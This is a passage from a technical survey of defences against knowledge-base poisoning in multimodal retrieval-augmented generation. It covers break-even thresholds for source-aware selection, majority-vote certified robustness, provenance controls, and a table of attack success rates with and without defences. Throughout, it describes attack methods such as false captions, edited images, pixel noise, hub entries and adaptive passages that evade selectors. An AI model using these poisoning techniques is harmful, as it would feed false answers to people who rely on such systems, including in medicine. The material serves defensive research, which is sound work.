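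Whether the defence is worthwhile also depends on how common bad evidence is. Let $L$ be the points it loses on clean text and $G$ the points it gains on corrupted text, both compared with using everything the retriever returns. It pays off on average only if the share $p$ of questions with corrupted text satisfies

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

The threshold is about 9% for Field-Selector ($L=2.7$, $G=26.1$) and about 21% for TextTrust. Eletter and colleagues rank methods by an average that weights clean and corrupted text equally, which suits a stress test but not most working systems. An operator might still accept a small loss on ordinary questions to avoid a rare dangerous answer.

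How well Field-Selector works depends on the model making the choice. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it lowered the score on corrupted text from 37.6 to 25.5. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised that score from 28.7 to 60.7, but the score on clean text fell from 84.5 to 61.1 because the model also treated good evidence as unreliable.

The experiment is a weak test of attacks through images. With clean text, corrupted images changed the scores of the retrieval-based methods by at most 2.6 points on average. Most of the questions could be answered from text, so the images had little to contribute. The models that rate the evidence also receive only details such as an image's title and caption, so an edited image can affect their choice only through the answer that another model generated from it.

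Two of the seven kinds of corruption resemble attacks on a knowledge base. One puts a false caption on an unchanged picture, and the other edits the picture to make it misleading. When the text was also corrupted, Field-Selector scored 74.0 with the false captions and 76.8 with the edited pictures. Using all the retrieved text and images scored 46.6 and 50.5. These gains are about the same as the average gain for corrupted text, so they probably come from rejecting the text rather than from detecting the false caption or the edit.

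Eletter and colleagues inserted the corrupted passages after retrieval and did not adapt them to the selector. A careful attacker would write passages that agree with each other and avoid claims the model is likely to identify as false. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses ambiguous diagnoses for this reason. Sun and colleagues' defence, which trains a model to judge whether each entry is helpful, has the same weakness.

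### Why guarantees for text don't transfer directly

Some defences for text have a mathematical guarantee, called certified robustness. One of them, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. Keeping the passages apart limits how much each one can affect the result.

The simplest version is a majority vote. Suppose that $k$ clean entries produce $n_1$ votes for the correct answer and $n_2$ for the next most common one. An attacker who replaces $m$ of those entries can at worst take $m$ votes from the correct answer and give them all to the other. The correct answer is certain to win if

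$$n_1-n_2>2m$$

For example, if four of five entries date the church to 1847 and one to 1850, the lead is three votes. One planted entry can't change the result, but two can. The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker writes in the planted entry.

This argument depends on the number of entries, not their content, so part of it applies to image-text pairs. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the text designs don't extend easily to continuous changes in images. One difficulty is that the user's picture goes into every separate run of the VLM, so altering it can change all $k$ votes at once. *HV-Attack* and *Medusa* alter this picture and plant no entries.

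The count is also less useful if someone slightly alters many genuine pictures, such as all those in a supplier's feed, because $m$ may then equal $k$ even though no single picture has changed much. A useful guarantee would have to bound how much pixel changes within a set limit can alter the retriever's ranking and the VLM's answer. This requires a different calculation from counting passages, and the bound must hold for every combination of pixel changes within that limit.

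Planted entries can defeat the vote without any noise. With five dirty-label entries, an attacker can fill every place in a list of three, and a majority vote cannot help when every entry in the list is false. The method also needs several benign entries that can each answer the question alone. Some WebQA questions require two pictures, so a VLM that receives one at a time may be unable to answer them.

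### Controlling who can write an entry

Provenance is a record of where an entry came from and who has changed it. Checking provenance doesn't depend on the entry looking false, so it could in principle stop false captions, edited details and copied photographs with wrong dates. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, recommends provenance checks for medical systems in *Query-Agnostic Poisoning of Medical Multimodal RAG*. It advises operators to record the origin of every image-text pair, restrict who may add one, review additions and keep a log that nobody can alter.

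Captions and pictures need separate controls. If a museum let only its staff upload photographs but let any visitor suggest a description, MM-MEPA would work even though every picture was genuine. Recording only who uploaded the picture would make the entry look trustworthy, even though someone else wrote the false description.

A log also helps after an attack. An operator who discovers one false date can use the log to find and remove everything else from the same account before users ask about it. If the knowledge base copies an open encyclopedia, the operator could also index only edits that have survived for about a week. This would exclude vandalism that volunteers quickly reverse, but it would also delay honest corrections by a week.

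*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, which automates part of this for agents that share documents. It checks where documents came from, uses a graph neural network to score their credibility, and validates knowledge across several sources. Credibility scores could also be useful for image-text pairs, but the picture and caption would need separate scores when different people supplied them.

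Provenance could also supply the limit on $m$ that a voting guarantee needs. If the retriever accepts at most one entry per contributor, an attacker needs a separate account for each place in the list, so the limit depends on how well the operator checks who opens accounts. Sources that copy from one another cause a similar problem, since one false edit may be retrieved under several names.

Records of origin also cannot stop an insider or someone who has taken over a trusted account. Promptfoo also recommends that a clinician or another trusted source validate retrieved evidence before it can influence an important diagnosis. In the medical attack described earlier, however, two doctoral students in medicine struggled to pick out the altered reports. A reviewer has a much better chance of spotting an altered report by comparing it with the hospital's original record than by only reading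 it.

Promptfoo recommends these controls but does not report how many attacks they stop or how many honest contributions they delay. It suggests testing them by planting harmless artificial entries in an isolated copy of the system and checking which ones reach the answers. Unlike a benchmark, such a test would show an operator how their own collection and review rules perform.

### Results by type of attack

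Arrows in the table show the attack's success rate, in percent, without and then with the defence. The row for source-aware selection gives answer scores instead, where higher is better. "Untested" means that no study discussed here reports a result for that combination. The figures come from different systems and collections, so they are comparable only within a cell. "Hub correction" refers to querybank normalisation, which lowers the scores of entries that are close to many typical queries.

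| Defence | Copied picture with false text | Pixel noise for one question | Hub for many questions | False caption on a genuine picture | Edited detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 98 → 95 | 94 → 74 on InfoSeek, 88 → 87 on OVEN | Untested | Planted caption retrieved as often as before | Untested |
| Exact duplicate removal | 98 → 54 on InfoSeek, 96 → 78 on OVEN | No effect | Untested | Untested | Untested |
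| Separate searches, merged | 100 → 85 | 95 → 65 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Purifying stored images | 96 → 92 | 88 → 22 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Image-caption similarity | Untested | Untested | Untested | Scores overlap, no detection rate | Untested |
| Forgery detector | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Blocks 3.89% |
| Safety filter and web fact-check | Untested | Blocks all sampled PoisonedEye entries | Untested | Untested | Blocks 22.78% |
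| Hub correction | Untested | Untested | Stops universal hubs, barely affects hubs for one subject | Untested | Untested |
| RoCLIP | Untested | 60 → 58 | 81 → 26, 63 → 32 and 87 → 38 | Untested | Untested |
| DSPrompt | Untested | 60 → 12 | 81 → 7, 63 → 4 and 87 → 1 | Untested | Untested |
| More retrieved entries | Stays above 80 | Falls sharply if honest entries outlast planted ones | Untested | Untested | 71 → 63 |
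| Source-aware selection | Untested | Untested | Untested | Answer score 47 → 74, with corrupted text as well | Answer score 51 → 77, with corrupted text as well |
| Provenance and write controls | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
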